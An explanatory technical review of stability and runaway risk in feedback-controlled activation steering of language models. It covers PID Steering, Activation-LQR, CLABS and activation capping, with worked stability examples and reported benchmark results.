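# Stability and runaway risk in self-adjusting steering of language models

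## Feedback control, steering vectors and what self-adjusting means

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it is running, without changing its trained weights. Usually, software adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the intermediate results of the model's calculations to make its text, say, more polite or less toxic. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a trained model, fine-tuning (which changes the weights) and prompting (which changes the input). An operator can remove a steering vector at any time to restore the original model. Ostermann and colleagues caution that steering does not by itself guarantee long-term stability.

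When the strength or direction of steering depends on what the model has just done, steering becomes a feedback loop, and its stability becomes a practical question. Some of these loops also adjust their own settings as they run. Engineers have studied such controllers since the 1950s, under the name adaptive control, and know several ways they can work well for a long time and then fail. To ask whether a steered language model could fail in the same ways, we need the engineers' terms and a clear idea of which steering methods they fit.

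### The parts of a feedback loop

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control textbook, defines feedback as connecting two or more systems so that they influence each other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when that cycle is broken.

In a heated room, the room and its radiator are the plant, the thing being controlled. The setpoint is the temperature on the dial, 20 °C. If the thermometer reads 17 °C, the error signal is the setpoint minus the reading, or 3 degrees. The gain is the controller's output per unit of error. With a gain of 500 watts per degree, the radiator gives 1,500 watts at 17 °C and 500 watts at 19 °C. Many household thermostats use the same error more crudely, only switching the heat on or off. A boiler on a timer is an open-loop controller because it burns for two hours every morning whatever the temperature. If somebody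 leaves a window open, the room stays cold.

The main reason for using feedback is that it can correct for disturbances nobody planned for, as the thermostat does with the window. FBSwiki also notes that a badly designed loop can become unstable and that sensor noise passes into the controlled system. If the thermometer hangs next to a lamp, it reads too high, and the thermostat turns the heating off while the room is still cold.

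Suppose a company wants to keep a language model polite. The plant is the model together with its growing context, because everything the model has written so far affects what it writes next. Open-loop steering adds the same politeness vector at the same strength throughout, however polite the text already is. Closed-loop steering needs a probe, a measurement that takes little compute and scores politeness from the model's internal state. The controller subtracts this score from the setpoint and steers in proportion to the difference, so the steering gets stronger when replies turn curt and weaker as the tone recovers.

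A push can vary in strength and still be open-loop. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a schedule that steers strongly at the start of a reply and more weakly with each step. The strength depends only on the step count, so it declines in the same way whether or not the model is on target. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), which studies text-to-speech models, argues against a constant push because its effects compound. The model continues from audio that the push has already altered, and nothing keeps its internal state within the region in which it was trained. The study's closed-loop alternative, a clamp, moves the state only by its current distance from the target, so the push shrinks to zero once the voice has the requested speed.

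Too small a gain leaves much of the error standing, while too large a gain can make it grow. Suppose that each unit of push raises the next reading by an amount b, and that the reading otherwise keeps its value. With gain K, the push is K times the current error e, and so

next error = (1 − bK) × e.

If bK is 0.5, the error halves at every step. If bK is 1.5, the error changes sign each time but still shrinks. If bK is 2.5, each correction overshoots so far that the error grows by half at every step.

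The same kind of limit appears in *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), which applies closed-loop steering to diffusion language models, which write by removing noise from a passage in stages. The loop is stable only if |γ − bK| is below 1, where γ is the share of a reading that carries over from one stage to the next and b is the model's sensitivity to the push. A second condition limits the gain on accumulated past errors. Because b varies between examples and nobody knows it in advance, the paper uses moderate gains. The controller could instead find its own gain while it runs, which would make the method adaptive control rather than ordinary feedback.

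### Making a steering vector and reading it back

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes a list of typically thousands of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which modifies the list. The list at a given layer is called the model's activation at that layer. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these lists, so that moving an activation along the right direction makes the concept more prominent in the text. Ostermann and colleagues treat this as a working assumption that may not hold equally well across models, layers and tasks.

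The common recipe for finding a direction needs two groups of examples. For each concept, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used 72 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same instruction and only one expressed the concept. For politeness, one would run the polite and the curt responses through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, average each group, and subtract:

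v = (average polite activation) − (average curt activation).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the polite examples happen to be longer, the vector will also push somewhat towards longer text. To steer, software replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α is the strength.

The same direction can serve as the probe. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, scale the vector to length one and take its dot product with the current activation, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average polite activation was (3, 1) and the average curt one (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which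 becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The dot product of this direction with an activation of (1.4, 5) gives a reading of 1.4. If the setpoint is 2.5, the error is 1.1, and adding 1.1 times the direction changes the activation to (2.5, 5), which gives a reading of exactly 2.5. Skifstad and colleagues prove that no smaller change to the activation would reach the target.

That exactness applies only to the reading at that layer. Later layers transform the activation further, and other features can affect the dot product because the directions for different concepts are not perfectly perpendicular. Keeping the reading at its setpoint therefore makes the text polite only to the extent that the reading tracks politeness.

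A second reason to steer only when necessary is that steering can damage the model's other behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that practitioners set α by ad hoc tuning, that too low a value fails to change behaviour meaningfully, and that too high a value can degrade the model's performance. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation-steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than their prompting baseline did without also doing more damage elsewhere.

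### Where the loop closes

Steering loops differ in where they next measure the effect of a correction. The shortest loops do so at a later layer, while the model is still computing the same token. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PID Steering, which treats successive layers as successive moments in time. Skifstad and colleagues object that PID Steering computes its control signals beforehand, "effectively yielding an open-loop solution", whereas their own controller reads the live activation at each layer. In both methods, the number of layers limits the length of the process, which begins again with every token. The two Gemma 2 models that Yang and colleagues tested, for example, have 26 and 42 layers.

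In other loops, the controller steers at one token or task step and measures the effect at later ones, after the model's own output has carried it forward. Such a loop can run for as long as the reply or task lasts. CLABS, a method from Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) in *Right Token, Right Time*, uses the current error and a running average of recent errors to decide at each token whether to steer. The measurement can also come from outside the model. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that control robots, and in one experiment the controller measures the height of a simulated robot's gripper, with a setpoint of twice its starting height.

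The longest feedback loops span multiple conversations and updates. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions and adjusts its steering after feedback from its user, and these adjustments persist into later sessions. An error too small to matter within one reply can therefore accumulate over weeks or months, which is not possible in a loop across 42 layers.

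### What the loop changes

A fixed-rule loop changes only its output. A thermostat of this kind supplies more heat on a cold day, but its gain, the watts it adds per degree of error, stays where the installer set it. A self-adjusting loop also uses what it observes to change its settings, which may be the gain, the steering vector, the setpoint or the model's weights. A thermostat that raised its own gain after every cold morning would be self-adjusting.

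Memory alone does not make a loop self-adjusting. The running average in CLABS changes at every token, but the gains that multiply it stay constant, so CLABS is a fixed-rule loop. The word "adaptive" is not a reliable guide to whether a method is self-adjusting, since it is part of CLABS's full name and also describes the open-loop decaying schedule. Yang and colleagues count a method as adaptive in their catalogue if its strength depends on the current activations or on a gate, as it does in eight of the 33 entries. The catalogue has no category for methods that revise their own settings during use.

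The assistant built by Xuan and colleagues revises its steering vectors in response to user feedback, without changing the underlying model's weights. Users can accept, reject or ignore a suggestion and rate five aspects of it, such as timing and tone, from 1 to 5. A rejection, an ignored suggestion or a rating below 3 triggers an update. For each aspect, the system keeps one running average of activations from responses the user turned down and another from the user's descriptions of what would have been better. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages. Negative feedback also raises the steering strength for that aspect, within a fixed range, and the strength decays when no recent feedback supports it.

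We can infer a possible route to runaway from this update rule. If a vector points the wrong way, stronger steering produces worse suggestions, the user complains again, and the complaint raises the strength further. Better examples may correct the vector in time, and the fixed range limits the strength in any case. Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,000 simulated users, with 100 opportunities to intervene for each, and in a study with 34 people. Users' ratings of the interactions improved, but the four measures cover interaction quality, timing and the understanding of preferences, not how the stored strengths change over time.

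### Five kinds of runaway

Loops can go wrong in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to confuse:

- Oscillation is a repeated swing of the measured behaviour above and below the setpoint, as each correction overshoots and calls for another in the opposite direction.
- Saturation is the state in which the push has reached its allowed limit and can no longer respond to the error.
- Drift is the slow, unbounded movement of one of the controller's settings under small, persistent errors.
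- Bursting is a sudden temporary instability that follows a long quiet period and ends in recovery.
- Collapse is the end state in which a model that updates itself gives one or a few answers to everything.

A fixed-rule loop can oscillate or saturate. Drift, in the sense of a gain that creeps upwards, requires a setting that changes, so it cannot occur in CLABS or PID Steering. Eshraghi and colleagues write that loops like theirs "can oscillate or drift", but the drift that CLABS corrects is the text moving away from its target. Bursting and collapse are also failures of loops that update themselves.

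Most published steering controllers are fixed-rule loops. PID Steering, CLABS and the controllers in Skifstad and colleagues and in *Noise Out, Bias In* all run on settings their designers fixed beforehand, and Xuan and colleagues likewise describe existing steering methods as typically relying on fixed directions learned offline. Experiments on steered language models can therefore show much about overshoot and limits but very little about drift or bursting. The evidence on self-adjusting loops comes largely from adaptive control and test-time learning. The proofs, simulations and machines of adaptive control concern plants other than language models. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines test-time learning as a model making lasting or semi-lasting changes to its own state from the data it encounters in use. The models studied in that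 field are often neural networks of the relevant general kind, but they usually change their weights or memory and seldom the gain of a steering controller.

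## Feedback across the layers of a model

PID Steering and Activation-LQR (Skifstad et al.) both treat the layer number as time, but they compute the steering adjustments differently.

### Layer number as time

PID Steering needs two sets of training prompts, for example toxic and harmless text. At each layer, the average activation on harmless prompts is the setpoint and the average on toxic prompts is the measured value. The error r(k) at layer k is the setpoint minus the measured value, which is also how steering vectors are usually computed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that common steering methods, which add a fixed multiple of this difference, amount to proportional control.

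A push at one layer changes what reaches the next. In the sequential version of the method, software therefore steers the toxic prompts at one layer, runs the result through that layer and only then measures the next error. To a first approximation, the average error follows

r(k+1) = A(k) r(k) − A(k) u(k) + w(k).

Here u(k) is the push, and A(k) describes how the layer transforms a small change in its input. In a real model A(k) is a large matrix, but a single number is enough to show the behaviour. If A is 1.2, the layer enlarges any deviation by a fifth. The disturbance w(k) accounts for what the averages leave out, namely that layers respond differently to different prompts and that their response to a large push is not exactly proportional to its size.

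The push has three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, which give PID its name:

u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd [r(k) − r(k−1)].

### What the three terms do

With the proportional term alone, the error at the next layer is A(1 − Kp) times the current error, plus the disturbance. If A = 1.2, Kp = 0.5 and the disturbance is a constant 0.1, each layer passes on 60% of the error and adds 0.1, so the error settles at 0.25. It cannot settle at zero because the proportional push shrinks with the error, and at zero error nothing would oppose the disturbance. Raising Kp to 1 still leaves an error of 0.1.

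The integral term adds up all earlier errors. While any error remains, the sum keeps changing, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero. The sum then provides the constant correction that cancels the disturbance.

The same memory causes overshoot. Suppose the error in the example starts at 1 and Ki is 0.1. Cancelling the disturbance takes an error sum of about 0.83, but the sum has passed 2 by the time the error reaches zero. The controller therefore keeps correcting in the same direction, and the error falls to about −0.31 after seven layers. Only negative errors can bring the sum back down, and the error does not return to zero until about the thirteenth layer, halfway through a 26-layer model.

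The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous layer. When the error is falling quickly, this term is negative and weakens the push before the setpoint is reached. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a small enough Kd reduces the first overshoot. How much it helps depends on the other gains. In the example, a Kd of 0.2 leaves the overshoot at about 0.31, because weaker early pushes let more error accumulate.

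Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the error in two networks, an untrained one with 150 layers and the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed this remaining error but caused a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller.

### When the loop is stable

Nguyen and colleagues give a sufficient condition for stability with proportional and integral action:

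q + Mh < 1.

M is the largest factor by which any layer can enlarge a deviation, h is the size of the integral gain, and q = M|1 − Kp| is an upper bound on the share of the error that proportional control passes on. With M = 1.2 and Kp = 0.5, q is 0.6. Because q + Mh must be less than 1, Mh must be less than 0.4, so h must be less than 1/3.

When the gain is just below the limit, the loop is stable but oscillates for a long time. By the paper's formula, the error shrinks fastest when the gain h = (1 − q)²/(4M), which is about 0.033 in this example. That gain reduces the overshoot from 0.31 to 0.03.

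In real layers, M seems to be much larger than 1.2, so fewer gains meet the condition. At Kp = 1, where q is zero, Nguyen and colleagues put the limit on the integral gain at 0.1355 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.23 for Gemma 2 9B, which implies that M is about 7.4 and 4.3, respectively. With M at 7.4, a proportional gain of 0.5 would violate the condition.

The condition also needs an assumption that its statement omits. The constant term in the published proof's characteristic equation has a sign error and should be q − Mh, not q + Mh. With the correct sign, the argument fails to establish stability whenever the integral gain is positive. The condition holds for a single reading if A has the same positive value at every layer, and for A = 1.2 the limit of 1/3 is exact. It can fail if layers reverse the sign of the error. With A = −1.2, Kp = 0.5 and Ki = 0.1, q + Mh is only 0.72, yet the error eventually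 grows by about 7% per layer. Nguyen and colleagues report that layers preserve the sign along the main direction of the error, so the condition is a reasonable guide for choosing gains, but it does not guarantee stability.

Integral action cannot cancel some disturbances, whatever the gain. A push has to pass through the layer before it can oppose the disturbance, and a layer may be unable to produce output in some directions. An error in such a direction persists, and its sum grows at every layer without having any effect. The integral term also lags behind a changing disturbance. Since each layer has its own weights, the disturbance will usually differ from layer to layer, so exact cancellation is an ideal case.

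### The toxicity experiment

To test the method on text, Nguyen and colleagues had models continue 1,000 prompts sampled from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. A trained classifier counted the toxic continuations, and the results are averages over 10 runs. On Gemma 2 2B, PID Steering reduced the toxic share from 4.17% to 0.51%. The best earlier method, a sequential form of proportional steering called Mean-AcT, reduced it to 0.68%. Both figures have a spread of 0.21 percentage points, so the two results overlap. A language model used as a second judge found a clearer difference, rating 3.40% of continuations toxic with PID Steering and 3.70% with Mean-AcT.

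Most of the gain over ordinary steering came from measuring each layer after steering the ones before it. Mean-AcT left 1.12% of continuations toxic without this sequential step and 0.68% with it. The integral and derivative terms removed a further 0.17 percentage points.

Steering moderately reduced the model's general performance. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 13.98 to 15.22 on Wikipedia sentences. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. Mean-AcT reduced performance slightly less, with a perplexity of 14.92 and an accuracy of 51.8%.

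In a sweep over the three gains on the same model, toxicity fell sharply as Ki rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. At high values of Ki the results became worse, particularly with no proportional term, but adding a small derivative term restored them. Overshoot would produce this pattern, although the sweep measured only the finished text and not the error at each layer. Settings with Kp = 0 also worked fairly well despite violating the stability condition. Because this model has only 26 layers, the loop may end before a slow instability grows large enough to affect the output.

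### Activation-LQR

Activation-LQR chooses its gains using a model of the layers. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard method from the 1960s for controlling a system whose response is linear, meaning that doubling a push doubles its effect. Transformer layers are not linear overall, but Skifstad and colleagues found that they are roughly linear near the activations that occur in practice.

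To test this, they computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes its response to small changes, for 50 inputs to Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the strongest directions of response, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) reports similar local linearity in a model that controls robots.

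If a layer responds similarly to different prompts, designers can compute its gain once and reuse it. LQR chooses the gains that minimise a total cost, in which a weight Q penalises squared deviations from the target and a weight R penalises squared pushes. The calculation, called a Riccati recursion, runs backwards from the last layer. With a single number per layer and S = Q at the end, each step is

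K = SA / (S + R), then S = A²SR / (S + R) + Q for the layer before.

With A = 1.2 and Q = R = 1, the gain is 0.60 at the last step, 0.76 at the step before it, and about 0.79 at earlier steps. An early error gets a stronger correction because later layers would enlarge it. A larger R weakens the correction at every step.

During use, the controller takes the probe reading v(k)·z(k) at each layer, where z(k) is the activation and v(k) the feature direction. The setpoint β(k) is a strength λ, chosen by the user, times the original distance between the two groups' averages at that layer. The push is

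u(k) = [β(k) − v(k)·z(k)] K(k) v(k).

The product K(k)v(k) is a fixed vector for each layer, while the error in brackets comes from the current activation. The control law is still proportional, with no integral term. In the one-number example, a constant disturbance of 0.1 would leave a residual error of about 0.17.

Skifstad and colleagues also bound how far the activations can stray from a planned path. If δ(k) is the deviation at layer k, then

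|δ(k)| ≤ |Φ(k,1)| |δ(1)| + Σ |Φ(k,i+1)| (|ε(i)| + ½L(i) |δ(i)|²),

where the sum runs over all layers i before k. Φ is the combined effect of the steered layers in between, ε is the mismatch in the planned path, and L measures how strongly a layer departs from linearity. If the steered layers shrink deviations, old errors fade, but every layer adds a new one.

The bound held in 10 test runs on Gemma 2 2B. Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from sampled runs, so a prompt unlike the samples could exceed that estimate. The theorem also assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from a fixed path, but the controller used for steering responds to one reading. The theorem therefore supports the design but does not guarantee how the deployed controller will behave.

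In the main experiment, Skifstad and colleagues ran 1,000 toxicity prompts five times on each model. They compared Activation-LQR with the stored-vector version of PID Steering and with their own Setpoint-PID controller, which applies the three PID terms to the live error. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, followed in brackets by the perplexity of the generated text under a separate model.

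| Model | Unsteered | PID Steering | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 1.50 (12.7) | 0.04 (192.0) | 0.04 (11.9) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.80 (11.7) | 0.18 (12.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.66 (375.9) | 0.12 (22.4) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.70 (7.6) | 0.66 (8.1) | 0.12 (8.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.96 (7.9) | 0.20 (8.8) | 0.14 (9.9) |
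| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.60 (8.2) | 0.12 (9.0) |

Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity on every model in the table, tying with Setpoint-PID on the smallest. On Llama 3.1 70B, the reduction was only fivefold, from 5.64% to 1.12%. MMLU accuracy changed little in the toxicity tests but fell more with steering for truthfulness. On Qwen 2.5 14B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53 to 76, while MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. Live measurement also slowed Llama 3 8B from about 47 tokens per second to 34.

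PID Steering performed worse than in the original study. On Gemma 2 2B, it left 0.86% of continuations toxic, compared with 0.50% for Mean-AcT, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found PID Steering the more effective of the two. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it did not reduce toxicity.

### Do precomputed vectors count as feedback?

Nguyen and colleagues call PID Steering a "closed-loop design", the description that Skifstad and colleagues dispute when they call it effectively open-loop.

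Each description fits a different stage. While software builds the vectors, there is a feedback loop across the layers, because each measurement includes the effects of earlier pushes and the next push depends on that measurement. The version in the toxicity experiment then adds the finished vectors unchanged to every new prompt. A harmless prompt gets the same push as a toxic one, and the vectors do not adjust if an unusual prompt shifts the activations unexpectedly. The objection is therefore correct for this version at run time. It applies less well to variants that remove an activation's component along the vector, because the amount they remove depends on the live activation.

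Building the vectors in advance lets designers check for runaway before release, because unstable gains would produce pushes that grow or alternate from layer to layer. Stored vectors can still be too strong for a particular prompt, but they cannot overreact to their own effects, as a live controller might.

Other work applies the same three-term law to errors measured while the model runs. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* applies it at each time step of a robot's task and limits the steering strength to between 0 and 20, because stronger steering made the robot perform worse. *Closing the Loop*, on music generation, separates "Spatial PID" from "Temporal PID". Temporal PID adjusts the strength at every generation step, and the paper describes it as a closed-loop controller.

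The results for Setpoint-PID give some indication of how much live feedback helps. It did far better than the stored vectors on Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B, only slightly better on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and worse on Qwen 2.5 3B. On the two smallest Llama and Qwen models, it also drove perplexity to 192 and 376, a sign of badly damaged text. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because Setpoint-PID also uses a different setpoint, which the user sets through λ. A cleaner test would be to record its average push at each layer, replay those pushes on new prompts and see how much of the benefit remained.

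The choice of setpoint also affects how the two live controllers compare. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, Skifstad and colleagues varied λ on Llama 3 8B. At λ = 1, Setpoint-PID left 2.7% of continuations toxic, and 19% of the words in its output were distinct, a rough measure of variety. Activation-LQR needed λ = 2 for a similar result, with 3.7% toxic and 17% distinct. The controllers differed more at stronger settings. Setpoint-PID at λ = 1.5 reduced toxicity to 0.7%, but only 7% of the words were distinct, while Activation-LQR at λ = 2.5 reduced it to 1.3% and kept 16% distinct. This may be partly because the integral term in Setpoint-PID keeps pushing until the reading meets the setpoint, even when the setpoint is too extreme for coherent text, whereas a proportional law that penalises large pushes stops before reaching it.

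## Feedback across tokens and task steps

In a loop across tokens, whatever the model does at one token becomes part of the input for the next, so an error can build up over thousands of steps instead of a few dozen layers.

### How a push carries over

Steering at one token affects later tokens in two ways. It can change which token the model picks, and the model then continues from that choice. It also changes the intermediate results that the model stores for each token and reuses to compute later ones. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effect of ordinary steering can therefore grow across both layers and tokens, which makes steering unstable and sensitive to its settings. Its proposed method edits the stored results once, after the model has processed the prompt, and adds nothing during generation.

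The total effect of repeated pushes depends on how much of each push's effect carries over to the next token. Suppose each push raises the probe reading by 0.5 and 80% of any rise carries over. Steering every token takes the reading to 0.5, then 0.9, then 1.22, and it levels off at 2.5, five times the effect of a single push. If the whole rise carried over, the reading would climb by 0.5 at every token and reach 50 after 100 tokens.

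Constant steering need not run away, but its final effect depends on a carry-over share that the designer has to measure or guess. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives one indication of the share's size. In a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times, the effect of an added direction lasted about 32 tokens.

### Adding compared with clamping

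Speech makes the build-up easy to measure. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* compares two rules that use the same direction v, which points from slow speech to fast speech. The reading s(h) is the activation's position along v, with zero at neutral speed. The unit Δ is half the distance between the average fast and slow readings, and the user requests a speed k in these units. The rules are

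adding: h ← h + kΔv

clamping: h ← h + [kΔ − s(h)]v.

If kΔ is 2, the additive rule adds 2 whether the reading is 0, 2 or 5, while the clamp adds 2, 0 or −3 to bring the reading to 2. The clamp is proportional control with a gain that removes the whole error in one step. Such a gain would normally be risky because the designer rarely knows how strongly the plant responds, but the clamp writes to the same activation it reads, so the response is known.

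The study tested both rules on three text-to-speech models, using a 17-word sentence and 20 or 50 voices. The table shows the results at a strong slow setting, k = −2. The first figure is the percentage of words a speech recogniser got wrong, and the figure in brackets is the percentage of recordings that never ended.

| Model | Unsteered | Adding | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.6 (0) | 86.1 (92) | 8.6 (0) |
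| MOSS-TTS | 13.5 (0) | 40.6 (25) | 9.1 (0) |
| CosyVoice2 | 7.3 (0) | 55.3 (0) | 16.2 (0) |

Clamping slowed the speech to between 59% and 72% of its original rate. In a second test, Qwen3-TTS spoke one very long sentence at a fast setting. With the additive rule, the voice kept speeding up until the end, but with the clamp it reached a faster rate within a few words and held it. This directly measures compounding, although in speech models, not text models.

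At the moderate speeds that users are more likely to request, the advantage mostly disappeared. Both rules left Qwen3-TTS and MOSS-TTS close to their unsteered quality. On CosyVoice2, clamping towards 25% faster speech raised the word error rate to 17.6%. The additive rule had an error rate of 4.1%, though it fell somewhat short of the requested speed. The clamp forces every token to the same reading, including tokens where natural speech would vary. That may be why it garbles CosyVoice2's speech, but the study does not establish the cause.

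### Capping the Assistant axis

A gentler rule intervenes only when the reading leaves an acceptable range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply such a rule to the character a chat model plays. They recorded activations from three models answering questions, both in their usual helpful assistant character and in up to 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts. The Assistant axis is the difference between the average activations in these two conditions. A low reading on this axis means the model has moved away from its usual character, and low readings are associated with more harmful answers.

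Their method, activation capping, applies

h ← h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0).

Despite the name, τ is a minimum. With τ = 10, a reading of 7 rises to 10, while a reading of 13 stays as it is. The rule can never raise a reading above τ at that layer. Lu and colleagues found they had to apply it at several layers together, 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit them by assigning the model a character. Scores on four tests of general ability did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

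The position of τ determines whether the cap acts only on abnormal states. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, many of them written in character, which is roughly the average reading for ordinary Assistant responses. If the readings for ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, the cap would act on about half of those responses, not only on abnormal ones.

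The threshold also comes from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's ordinary state in 31 languages with this threshold, and only the English average was above it. In the other 30 languages, the cap would act on the model's ordinary state, and it would push hardest in languages with little training text. Yoo and colleagues measured only where these states lie, so how the extra pushes would affect the model's answers is unknown.

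Lu and colleagues also tracked the reading over conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. It stayed high in conversations about coding and writing but fell when users discussed emotional troubles or questioned the model about its own nature. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading but poorly predicted the change from the previous reading. Lu and colleagues conclude that the reading depends mainly on the latest message and less on the previous reading. Much of the feedback across turns therefore seems to pass through the user, whose next message responds to what the model wrote. A linear model of the activations alone would miss this feedback.

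### CLABS, step by step

CLABS keeps the steering strength fixed and uses feedback to decide at each token whether to steer. Eshraghi and colleagues give it a budget for the share of tokens it may steer on average.

1. It takes the dot product of the current activation with a fixed direction, subtracts the average from a set of calibration texts and divides by their standard deviation. A standardised reading ŝ of −1 means that the activation is one standard deviation less aligned with the target than usual.
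2. It computes the error e = s* − ŝ, where s* is the setpoint.
3. It updates a leaky integral, ē ← (1 − β)ē + βe. This is a running average in which old errors fade, and it covers roughly the last 1/β tokens.
4. It computes a steering probability, p = p₀ + κp e + κi ē, limits it to between 0 and 1, and steers the token with that probability.

Suppose the proportional gain κp is 0.4, the integral gain κi is 0.5, the memory setting β is 0.1 and the base probability p₀ is 0.1. If the error is 0.5 and the running average was 0.2, the new average is 0.23 and the steering probability is 0.415.

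The average makes CLABS respond more to lasting errors than to brief ones. With these gains, a steady error of 1 eventually raises the probability by 0.9. An error that switches between 1 and −1 at every token moves the probability up and down by only about 0.43.

To study stability, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the reading responds to steering according to

ŝ(t+1) = φŝ(t) + (1 − φ)s₀ + g m(t) + noise.

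Here φ is the persistence, the share of a reading that carries over to the next token, and s₀ is the level at which the reading settles without steering. The steering gain g is the rise caused by steering one token, and m is 1 if CLABS steers the token and 0 if it does not. Combined with the four steps, and leaving out the noise, this gives

e(t+1) = (φ − gκp) e(t) − gκi ē(t) + N,

where N = (1 − φ)(s* − s₀) − gp₀ is constant. The loop therefore has two changing quantities, the error and its running average. Its behaviour depends on two numbers called eigenvalues, the factors by which the two basic patterns of deviation multiply at each token. If both are smaller than 1 in size, deviations die out. A negative eigenvalue means that a deviation changes sign every time.

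With a = φ − gκp, Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if

0 ≤ a < 1 and gκi < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β.

The first condition stops the proportional term from reversing the error in a single step. The second limits the integral gain and becomes easier to meet as the memory gets longer.

Stability does not bring the error to zero. In the long run the running average equals the error itself, so the integral term acts only as extra proportional gain. The remaining offset is

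N / [1 − φ + g(κp + κi)].

With φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, p₀ = 0 and a setpoint one standard deviation above the unsteered level, the offset without feedback is 1. Proportional action alone halves it, and adding the integral term reduces it to 0.31. A true integral, like the one in PID Steering, would remove the offset but would also keep every past error in its sum.

### What happens if the gain is wrong

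In the same example, with g = 0.5, a is 0.6 and both stability conditions hold easily. The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.675, so the slower-decaying pattern of deviation halves in about three tokens.

Suppose the designer chose those gains for g = 0.5, but each steered token actually raises the next reading by 5. Then a is −1.2, and the eigenvalues are 0.8 and −1.35. Any deviation in the pattern with eigenvalue −1.35 changes sign at every token and grows by 35%, so a swing of 0.1 standard deviations passes 1 after eight tokens. The computed probability soon reaches its limits of 0 and 1. Clipping stops the swing from growing but does not make the loop settle, and CLABS may keep alternating between steering too readily and not steering at all.

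These gains leave a wide margin. One eigenvalue stays at 0.8 for any g, and the other is 0.9 − 0.45g. The loop leaves the certified region at g = 2 and becomes unstable near g = 4.22, so the designer could underestimate the response more than eightfold before the linear model predicted growing swings. The experiments used κp = 1, κi = 0.2 and β = 0.2, which leave a smaller margin. At the same persistence of 0.8, the loop leaves the certified region at g = 0.8 and becomes unstable near g = 1.76. Eshraghi and colleagues report no measured values of φ or g for the models they steered, so readers can't tell from the published figures how close those loops came to either limit.

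Eshraghi and colleagues state that the certificate covers only the linear model, and only while the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. The real system has corrections that the linear model leaves out. One restores each steered activation to its original length, and another keeps the activation's component along the steering direction between 0 and 40. Both limit the effect of steering and would probably make a runaway less likely.

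The proof's assumption that g is constant is a harder problem. Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the success of CLABS to steering affecting some tokens more than others. They note that if steering had the same effect on every token, it would not matter on average which ones the controller chose. The proof therefore excludes the variation that makes the method useful. A cautious designer could check the conditions against the largest g that occurs instead of the average, but the proof still would not cover a response that changes from token to token.

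### How CLABS compares with steering every token

Eshraghi and colleagues tested CLABS on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using it to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. For the two emotions, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half of the tokens.

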